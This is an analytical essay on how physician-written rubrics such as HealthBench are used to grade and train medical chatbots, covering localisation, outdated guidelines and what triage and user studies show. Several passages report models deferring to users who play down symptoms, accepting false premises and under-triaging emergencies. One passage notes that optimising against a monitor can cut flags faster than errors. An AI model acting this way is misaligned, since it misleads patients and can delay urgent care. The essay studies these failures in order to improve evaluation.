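OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages, or billions a week, concern healthcare. If "billions" means two billion, people send about 200,000 of these messages a minute, and in three and a half minutes they send as many as the total number of answers physicians have reviewed since the work began.

Physicians will not catch up at the pace OpenAI reports, which is one new review every few minutes. If that means one every three minutes, day and night, they add about 175,000 reviews a year and would have needed four years to reach 700,000. ChatGPT had existed for less than four years in June, so much of the reviewing must have happened faster.

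A random sample can measure a common fault well even if it is a tiny share of the traffic, because its accuracy depends on its size and hardly at all on that share. If a model left out important warning signs in 2 per cent of its answers, 700,000 answers picked at random would contain about 14,000 examples. OpenAI does not describe its sample as random, but its physicians would still see common faults many times.

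Many of these faults also appear in answers about other conditions. A physician who marks down an answer for not asking how a child is breathing can help teach the model to ask for missing details about a rash or a headache too. Lyu and colleagues found some evidence that this takes relatively few examples. They trained their small model on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 different questions, using the same total computation for each set, so the model went through the smaller sets more often. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose with every increase in the number of questions, but the largest gains came between 1,000 and 5,000.

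Medical facts carry over less easily from one condition to another. In one HealthBench conversation, a person with sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disorder, asks which painkiller to buy. An answer loses points under the rubric if it doesn't list danger signs such as fever and chest pain. A model that has learned from reviews of ordinary colds to reassure people about a mild fever could give this person dangerous advice, and more reviews of colds would not correct the mistake.

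A topic that comes up in one health message in a million would still come up 2,000 times a week. A random sample of 700,000 messages would contain 0.7 examples on average and would have about a 50 per cent chance (e^−0.7) of containing none. Developers can search for rare topics, but they also have to find a physician who knows the subject.

OpenAI's network has more than 260 physicians, who cover 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties. Those countries and specialties make 1,560 pairs, such as paediatrics in Kenya. If each of 260 physicians works in one country and one specialty, they can cover at most a sixth of the pairs. OpenAI does not publish how the physicians are distributed across the pairs. Becker's Hospital Review names 13 HealthBench contributors who work for American health systems, but its list doesn't show where the others practise.

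A company spokesperson also told Becker's that many of the 260 physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health had worked on HealthBench. Adding up the physicians on OpenAI's different projects would count some people twice. The overlap also means that something these physicians don't know could be missing from both the product and the test OpenAI uses to judge it.

### Advice that depends on the country

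In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and their criteria suited Japan. *JHealthBench-L* later adapted 79 conversations more carefully. The model judged 82.1 per cent of the conversations usable without changes, but only 39.1 per cent of the sets of criteria. It judged that another 2,855 sets needed adjustment and that 189 did not apply in Japan at all.

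The share of faulty criteria may be much lower than 61 per cent. Gemini was instructed to give one overall verdict on each conversation's rubric, so the three counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, although HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria. A single foreign telephone number could therefore put a whole rubric in the group needing adjustment. If every rubric had 11 criteria and problems occurred independently, faults in about 8 per cent of criteria would be enough to affect 61 per cent of rubrics. No Japanese physician checked the verdicts, so the rubric figure is also uncertain.

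The examples show how a sensible criterion can penalize a reasonable answer. A user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 answered in Japanese, suggesting lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a food made from fermented soybeans. The automated grader withheld the points, partly because the criterion listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Using that criterion as a reward would train the model to replace familiar foods with ones less common in Japan.

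A more serious example concerns a person with psoriasis who cannot afford to return to the clinic. The criterion distinguishes short, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, from longer use under supervision. Hisada and colleagues consider this distinction dangerous in Japan, where clobetasol requires a prescription. It also requires one in the United States, so the criterion may be questionable there too.

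GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 on the Japanese version of HealthBench, compared with the 0.479 OpenAI published for the original. On the global health conversations, its score fell from 0.398 to 0.338. Unsuitable criteria probably explain part of the drop, but the researchers also used machine translation, graded Japanese answers against English criteria and ran the test only once.

A test written for one country avoids some of these problems but creates others. The general criteria that Zheng and colleagues offer their physicians favour Chinese guidelines over foreign ones, discourage drugs that China's regulator has not approved, and call for referrals that follow the country's hospital tiers. Advice that a parent in Shanghai needs could therefore mislead a parent in Boston. Zheng and colleagues say that researchers would have to validate the test again before using it in another health system.

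Mutisya and colleagues make a similar case for Africa. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they object that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and makes Western assumptions about care. Their guideline-based criteria would draw on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization documents, but they ran no evaluation. The published documents do not show whether they had or sought funding for one. Their criticism is plausible, but nobody has measured how much these gaps change a model's score or the advice it gives.

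*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) gives a clearer idea of what local review requires. Its physician reviewers judged care at clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than physicians, see many patients in quick succession. The reviewers had to consider which diseases are common locally, how clinicians there usually practise and what resources they have, and their instructions included guidance on tuberculosis and rheumatic fever.

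Rheumatic fever can follow an untreated streptococcal throat infection and damage the heart. A criterion might deduct points from any answer that recommends antibiotics for a child's sore throat without a positive test. This is reasonable where tests are easy to get and rheumatic fever is rare, but it could penalise the safer answer where the disease is common and the clinic has no tests.

Physicians can partly address this by naming the country in the conversation or by giving points to an answer that asks where the child lives. OpenAI reports that, in a comparison of 3,500 responses, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to adapt to local healthcare less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote answers without AI. OpenAI's announcement doesn't break the results down by country, so the average could hide poor results in countries with few reviewers.

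### When guidelines change

A criterion can also become outdated in the country where it was written. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which it recommends that women start routine mammograms from 50 to 40. A 2023 criterion that gave points for telling a 42-year-old American that routine screening starts at 50 would have matched the Task Force's advice at the time. It would now reward outdated advice, although the same answer would still fit England, where the NHS starts inviting women at about 50.

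An outdated criterion does the most harm when used as a reward, because it can train a model that already gives the new advice to return to the old advice. The model would then score higher on a test that uses the same criterion.

Keeping criteria up to date with clinical guidelines is a large job. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collected 6,115 guideline documents from health departments, hospitals and medical societies, and kept 4,792 after removing weaker documents such as consensus statements. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about nine new guidelines a week. Most would affect no criterion in a given test, but where criteria lack citations, as in HealthBench, someone has to work out which criteria a changed guideline affects.

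No study has measured how quickly rubrics become outdated. Kaul and Khurshid checked HealthBench Professional only once, so the 28 criteria that a guideline contradicted may have become outdated or may never have matched the guideline. They published their result for every criterion, so other researchers could repeat the check in a year and see which criteria were no longer supported. A language model could again do most of the work, and physicians could examine the criteria whose status had changed.

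### From 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

Lyu and colleagues call physician review expensive and hard to scale, so they looked for reusable parts of the rubrics. With physicians' help, they sorted questions by how urgent they are, whether important information is missing, whether the user has medical training, and which of 21 kinds of task the user wants done. GPT-5.1 assigned each finished rubric to these categories. A program then grouped similar criteria within a category, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in one sentence. The grouping and summarising continued until only a few candidates remained for physicians to edit.

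The result was 119 principles. The original rubrics were drafted with 7 to 20 criteria each, or 49,000 to 141,000 in total, so each principle represents at least 400 criteria on average. Under one principle, for possible emergencies, an answer should calmly explain the possible danger, give the next steps in order, and say when and where to seek care.

For each new question, GPT-5.1 picks the categories, retrieves the matching principles (22.9 on average), and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria. Lyu and colleagues produced criteria for another 16,872 questions this way, without having a physician review each rubric.

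| Model and training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all questions | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, physician-corrected rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Small model, principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Small model, principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |
| Larger model before training | 15.0 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 67.0 |
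| Larger model, principles, 16,872 more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 |

With the same questions, the principles did about as well as the corrected rubrics on HealthBench but 3.9 points worse on medical reasoning. Adding questions recovered part of that loss and raised the other scores. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 33.4 per cent on HealthBench Hard, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 31.6 per cent.

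It is unclear how much of this success comes from physicians. Lyu and colleagues did not train the larger model on physician-corrected rubrics, and they did not train either model on the 16,872 extra questions using rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted alone. The improvement from the extra questions might have been similar without the principles.

Using principles also saves only a modest amount of money. Physician-corrected rubrics for the extra questions would have cost about $36,000 at $2.16 each, or $174,000 to $227,000 at Mercor's rates. That might be too expensive for a university group, but not for a large developer. A developer may have better reasons to use principles, namely the delay and the difficulty of finding enough suitable physicians.

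The principles lose mainly medical detail. GPT-5.1 would probably label the parent's question about green mucus as a possible emergency with missing information, sent by a layperson. The matching principles could lead to criteria such as asking how the child is breathing and saying when to see a doctor. They are less likely to lead to the criterion "states that mucus colour does not show a bacterial infection", because that fact concerns one symptom and would be lost when thousands of criteria are condensed into a few sentences.

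GPT-5.1 could add the fact itself, since the instructions for producing training criteria do not forbid it, but no physician would check it. A second version of the tool helps a model revise an answer before the user sees it. This version does forbid new medical requirements beyond the principles and the user's situation. It raised the HealthBench Hard scores of several models even without training, although the benefit levelled off after a few revisions.

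Because it lacks detail, advice to explain danger calmly and say where to get help will probably still hold when guidelines next change, and it applies in Nairobi as well as in Boston. A criterion about the right age for a mammogram depends on current local guidelines, but it can catch a false statement that the general principle would miss.

### Criteria written from search results

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep the medical detail without asking a physician to write it. The system searches selected medical websites, condenses the results and breaks them into single facts. It also infers the user's needs and any missing details from their message. It then drafts criteria with points, checks them against the facts and the user's needs, and fills any gaps. The process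 takes about 43 seconds per question.

The system's rubrics covered 50.2 per cent of what physicians required in their own rubrics for 254 English conversations from HealthBench. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without a search covered 40.8 per cent. On a Chinese test, the system's rubrics covered only 31.9 per cent of the experts' requirements.

Only 29.2 per cent of the requirements in the generated rubrics matched one in the physicians' rubrics, and another language model judged the matches. Some of the rest may be good points that the physicians overlooked, while others may be irrelevant or wrong. No physician sorted them, and having physicians do so would use up some of the time that the system saves.

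The search results seem to matter less than the user's message. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that works out what the user needs, coverage fell by 14.6 points, compared with 0.4 points when they removed the step that breaks the evidence into single facts. A search could find the latest guideline for the user's country, which would help with outdated and unsuitable criteria, but the experiments did not test this.

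The generated rubrics also missed most small but important errors. Chen and colleagues took good answers and had a model introduce one fault into each, such as removing a warning or changing the advice on how urgently to seek care. With the generated rubric, an automated grader scored the good answer higher in 38.2 per cent of pairs and tied the two in the rest. Without a rubric, it preferred the good answer in 18.5 per cent. The researchers did not test physicians' rubrics on these pairs, so it is unknown how much better those would have done.

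One test compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics as guidance for revision. A small model wrote answers that scored about 59 per cent on HealthBench's criteria, then revised them. Revising without a rubric added 5.5 points, revising with the generated rubrics added 9.2, and revising with the physicians' rubrics added 15.2. The last figure overstates the benefit of the physicians' rubrics, because the same criteria guided the revision and scored the result. Compared with revision without a rubric, the generated rubrics added 3.7 points and the physicians' rubrics added 9.7.

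## What still goes wrong when people use the models

The argument for physician review ultimately assumes that better answers help the people who ask for them. Most of the published evidence doesn't show whether they do, because grading an answer is much easier than finding out what someone did after reading it.

### Physicians' ratings of models and of other physicians

For a comparison published in June, OpenAI had physicians write replies to representative health conversations. The physicians had unlimited time and could search the internet, but could not use AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users of ChatGPT have had since May, above the physicians for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. Its highest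 rating was 89.9 per cent, for instruction following, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. The model also missed warning signs, missed a need for referral and failed to ask for missing details less often than the physicians did.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had compared models with physicians on HealthBench Professional, whose tasks come from clinicians. The Decoder reports these scores:

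| Source of the answers | Score | Lead over physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

GPT-5.4 alone scores only slightly higher than the physicians, so most of ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead comes from what the product adds to the model, including a medical literature search. The physicians could search the web, but OpenAI's tool may suit these tasks better. The scores are for April's systems. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as its larger models across its health tests, and in November it announced "stronger clinical answers" in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

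OpenAI designed and ran both comparisons. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that the company has not published the June results for outside review. Other researchers can rerun HealthBench Professional, however, because its data are public. OpenAI didn't say in its June announcement whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. If the panel knew, it may have judged those answers more harshly, as seems to have happened in the earlier experiment with GPT-3.

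In an independent study, researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two services built for clinicians. According to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the study used 500 questions in the style of American licensing exams, 500 tasks that test agreement with physicians' judgement, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked during routine work. The general-purpose models did better on all three sets. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent and GPT 94.2, while both specialised services scored about 89.

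EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cautions that general models learn from public data that include medical exams, and that OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the tests the study used. These objections apply less to the 100 clinicians' questions, where physicians rated the general models' answers as more accurate, complete and clear than the medical tools' answers. This supports the view that current models answer medical questions well, but the study compared AI tools only with each other, on questions that clinicians had worded.

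### How a model can outscore the physicians behind its rubric

A model can beat physicians on criteria that other physicians wrote, partly because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. A physician replying to the parent may not think to mention skin pulling in under the child's ribs, but would see that it belongs in a reply that mentions it. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this difference. The rubric only has to distinguish the better of the model's own attempts, so the model can learn to write answers that none of its graders would have written unaided.

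A rubric can also combine what several physicians know. Suppose three physicians each independently think of 60 per cent of the points that a good answer could include, and the rubric contains every point any of them thought of. It will then include about 94 per cent of the possible points (1 − 0.4³). A fourth physician of equal ability, writing alone, will meet only about 60 per cent of the criteria, despite knowing as much as each of the other three. More complete answers score higher, as earlier sections showed, and a model can add a sixth or seventh point with less effort than a physician can.

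A model can outscore physicians without knowing more medicine or making fewer dangerous mistakes. Physicians may lose most of their points for leaving things out, and models for stating something false, but a single average doesn't distinguish between these errors.

### A 71 per cent fall from an unknown level

Tests use a fixed set of conversations, so OpenAI also monitors what people actually ask. The share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71 per cent in two months. The release of GPT-5.5 Instant during that period may account for some of the fall.

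OpenAI doesn't say what share of responses had a flagged issue at the start. If it was 10 per cent, it is now 2.9 per cent, or 29 million in every billion responses. If it was 1 per cent, it is now 0.29 per cent, or 2.9 million in every billion. The company counts billions of health messages a week. The fall is 71 per cent in both cases, so that figure is little help in estimating how many errors remain.

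The number of flags can also differ from the number of errors, because an automated monitor can flag a correct statement or miss a false one. The Decoder nevertheless describes the result as a fall in incorrect health statements. If OpenAI used the same monitor to choose between versions of a model, the flags could fall faster than the errors, much as a training score can rise faster than quality.

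Longer responses are also more likely to be flagged, because one issue is enough to flag a response. If the monitor flagged 1 per cent of statements at random, cutting responses from 30 statements to 10 would reduce the share of responses flagged from 26 per cent to 9.6 per cent without making any single statement more reliable. Readers would still see fewer false statements, but the shorter responses might also leave out a warning, which a monitor for factual errors is not designed to count. OpenAI does not report how the length of its answers changed.

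To estimate the remaining errors, OpenAI would need to publish the starting error rate and have physicians check random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses. The unflagged sample matters more because it would show which errors the monitor fails to catch.

### Emergencies that get too little urgency

The most serious remaining error is sending someone to hospital too late. The best-known evidence is the test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, in which the product accepted a delay in more than half of the emergencies. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* adds that the product recommended too much urgency in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases and did well on cases of intermediate urgency. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the product recognised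 strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed other emergencies, including the early stages of respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

The headline rate of 51.6 per cent is based on only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked the study's published data and found that the rate represents 33 of 64 answers, which came from 16 versions each of two asthma cases and two diabetic ketoacidosis cases. These were the only cases for which the emergency department was the single acceptable answer, so the strokes and allergic reactions that the product recognised apparently don't count towards the rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 39 to 64 per cent if the 64 answers were independent, but they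 aren't. A test with two diagnoses also can't show how often the product misses emergencies in general.

The original test also told the model to answer with one of four letters, to use only the information in the message and to ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. They could not use ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. On the four emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency at these rates:

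| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

Free-text answers look far more dangerous partly because the grading scale has no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer counted as too slow had recommended care the same day, and the graders chose "within 24–48 hours" for it. In 60 per cent of the free-text answers, going to hospital depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. A real conversation would continue from there, but the test ended after one reply.

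The same researchers found the opposite effect when they wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter and GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times, but both recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time in both formats. The effect of the format therefore depends on the model and the case, and neither format gives a rate that would apply elsewhere.

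The replication shows that the 51.6 per cent figure is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. Half of the free-text answers to these emergencies recommended only same-day care, which may be too late for some asthma attacks.

A rubric can catch this error if the message contains the signs of danger. A criterion such as "Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now" is easy to check, but it is harder to decide when a rubric should include it. On HealthBench, physicians disagreed in about a quarter of their judgements about emergency referrals. In the Australian study, a physician reviewed 15 deliberately difficult answers, and the urgency he considered right fell within the test's accepted range for only 6 of them. A rubric should also deduct points for unnecessary referrals. If it only rewards sending people to hospital, training will worsen the other error that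 AAFP reports, and a parent may spend the night in a waiting room with a child who has an ordinary cold.

### Facts the user never supplies

All the tests described so far gave the model a complete message written or chosen by a researcher. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers at the University of Oxford let people write their own messages. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

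The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. The chatbot groups chose the right course of action, meaning where to go for care, less than 44.2 per cent of the time, and none differed significantly from the control group.

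In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in 65.7 to 73.2 per cent of conversations, about 69 per cent on average. About 26 points of the drop from 94.9 per cent arose because the models named no relevant condition, and at least another 34 because participants' final answers omitted a relevant condition that the model had named.

Incomplete descriptions explain much of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything else.

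The models were also inconsistent when people did describe dangerous symptoms. Two participants sent very similar messages about a sudden headache caused by bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A rubric can reward an answer for asking how the child is breathing, but it checks only that the model asked. The parent may not know what fast breathing looks like, may answer a different question, or may have closed the app. Grading the next reply requires someone to play the parent, and a model is a poor substitute. When the Oxford researchers replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. They also found different scenarios hard than people did.

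The models in this study date from 2024. OpenAI's panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often fails to ask for context, so it should get more of the information it needs if people answer its questions. The participants were also pretending to be ill. Someone with a real headache can feel how bad it is and notice new symptoms, but may be too frightened to describe them clearly, so real patients could do better or worse.

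### Good advice that does not get through

Participants in the Oxford study often saw a relevant condition on the screen and then left it out of their final answer, and this second loss was larger than the first. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given 34 per cent, so participants were hardly able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Some judged by the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

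Going to the right place for care matters more than naming the condition, but the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants would often have been wrong even if they had followed the models perfectly. Better answers could have helped here, and physicians' criteria are one way to get them.

Criteria can also make an answer harder to misread. A physician can require that it put the most urgent step first, use plain words and explain why one possibility is more likely than another. But a rubric with many content criteria encourages the model to list more possibilities, and the participants were already struggling to choose between two.

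Even a well-designed rubric assesses only the text of an answer, so it can miss a reader's misunderstanding. The careful answer about green mucus could meet every criterion, and the parent could still take "colour does not show a bacterial infection" to mean that the child can't have one. A developer would discover this only by asking parents what they understood. Tests of knowledge can also be a poor guide to how well people do with a model's help. In the Oxford study, the models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions where the people using them scored below 20. The researchers didn't compare their results with HealthBench, which tests communication as well as knowledge and might predict users' success better than an exam.

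### False premises that the model accepts

A user can also give the model false information. The parent might write, "I know green means it's bacterial, so how much of the leftover amoxicillin should I give her?" If the model gives an accurate dose for a four-year-old without correcting the mistake, its answer contains no false statement but helps the parent act on a false belief.

The test of ChatGPT Health offers indirect evidence about this. According to epocrates, playing down the symptoms in a case made the product much more likely to recommend less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If it gave such advice in 10 per cent of neutral cases, that ratio would raise the share to about 57 per cent. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

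Some models are more easily misled than others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 versions of each of two emergencies, the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and failed especially when the message played down the symptoms. GPT-5.2 had usually chosen the wrong letter for the researchers' own asthma case, so its perfect result may not carry over to other descriptions.

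Playing down a symptom is somewhat different from holding a false belief about medicine, because a patient who says that the wheezing is not too bad may be right. A model therefore has some reason to take the patient's view into account. The parent's belief about green mucus is false whatever the child's condition. These results suggest that models can defer too much to the user, but they don't measure how often models accept a medical misconception.

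Rubrics are better suited to catching this error than the other three, because a grader needs only the user's message, which contains the false premise, and the model's answer. A suitable criterion would be "corrects the belief that green mucus means a bacterial infection before discussing any dose." The physician writing it must know that the belief is false. The conversations chosen for grading must also include such mistakes, because a model that fails to correct the belief might still correctly answer a neutral question about whether a cold needs antibiotics.

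### Judging models by what happens to patients

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, an essay for the University of California, San Francisco's centre on diagnostic excellence, Ranji argues that the decisive test of diagnostic AI for patients will be its performance in real triage, where he thinks human clinicians are still ahead. Kaul and Khurshid go further and want medical AI judged by the results of treatment. They compare its present state with medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied heavily on expert opinion and trials often tracked something easier to measure than patients' health, such as the level of a substance in the blood. A drug could improve a blood test result without preventing any deaths. A rubric score has both weaknesses, since it is based on expert opinion and measures the quality of an answer rather than the patient's health.

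Kaul and Khurshid also object to how models learn. Doctors in training spend years seeing what happens to patients after treatment, but the language models that Kaul and Khurshid reviewed learn mostly from text, including publications and guidelines, and sometimes from patients' notes and scans. Only some small models, which process sequences of events from health records instead of language, were trained on treatments together with their results, such as recovery or death. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use such data, from medical databases and randomised experiments, in both training and testing. They argue that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard for a model to surpass experts, or for anyone to notice if it does. They think medical AI should eventually help write guidelines as well as learn from them.

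Their proposal would help most with misconceptions that physicians share. A criterion based on outcome data such as the sinusitis trial would reward the careful answer about mucus colour even if every physician on the panel disagreed. But it would still test only the answer. A model could identify exactly which treatments work and still fail to help the participants in the Oxford study. Finding out whether chatbots help people therefore requires a different kind of outcome data, on what happens to the people who use them.

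Both kinds of evidence are hard to collect. Records from ordinary care can mislead, because doctors tend to give antibiotics to sicker children, who may then do worse than children who got none. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't has the same problem. Randomised trials avoid this problem but take time. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in 2026, when the models they had tested were already obsolete. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant within about two months.

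Serious harm is also rare, and most children with colds recover whatever their parents read. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that a trial needs in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If better answers reduced a serious complication from 10 in 10,000 children to 8, a trial would need about 360,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If better answers instead reduced the share of parents who give leftover antibiotics from 10 per cent to 8, about 3,300 parents in each group would be enough.

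Measuring what parents do is therefore much more practical, and every large developer has enough users to do it. A developer could randomly give consenting users one of two versions of a model, then ask a week later whether they had given the antibiotics and whether the child had seen a doctor. Their answers would still be a substitute for measuring health, like the blood tests that Kaul and Khurshid criticise, but a closer one than a rubric score. The results would also depend on who replies, since parents whose child ended up in hospital might be the least likely to answer a survey from the company whose chatbot had told them to wait.
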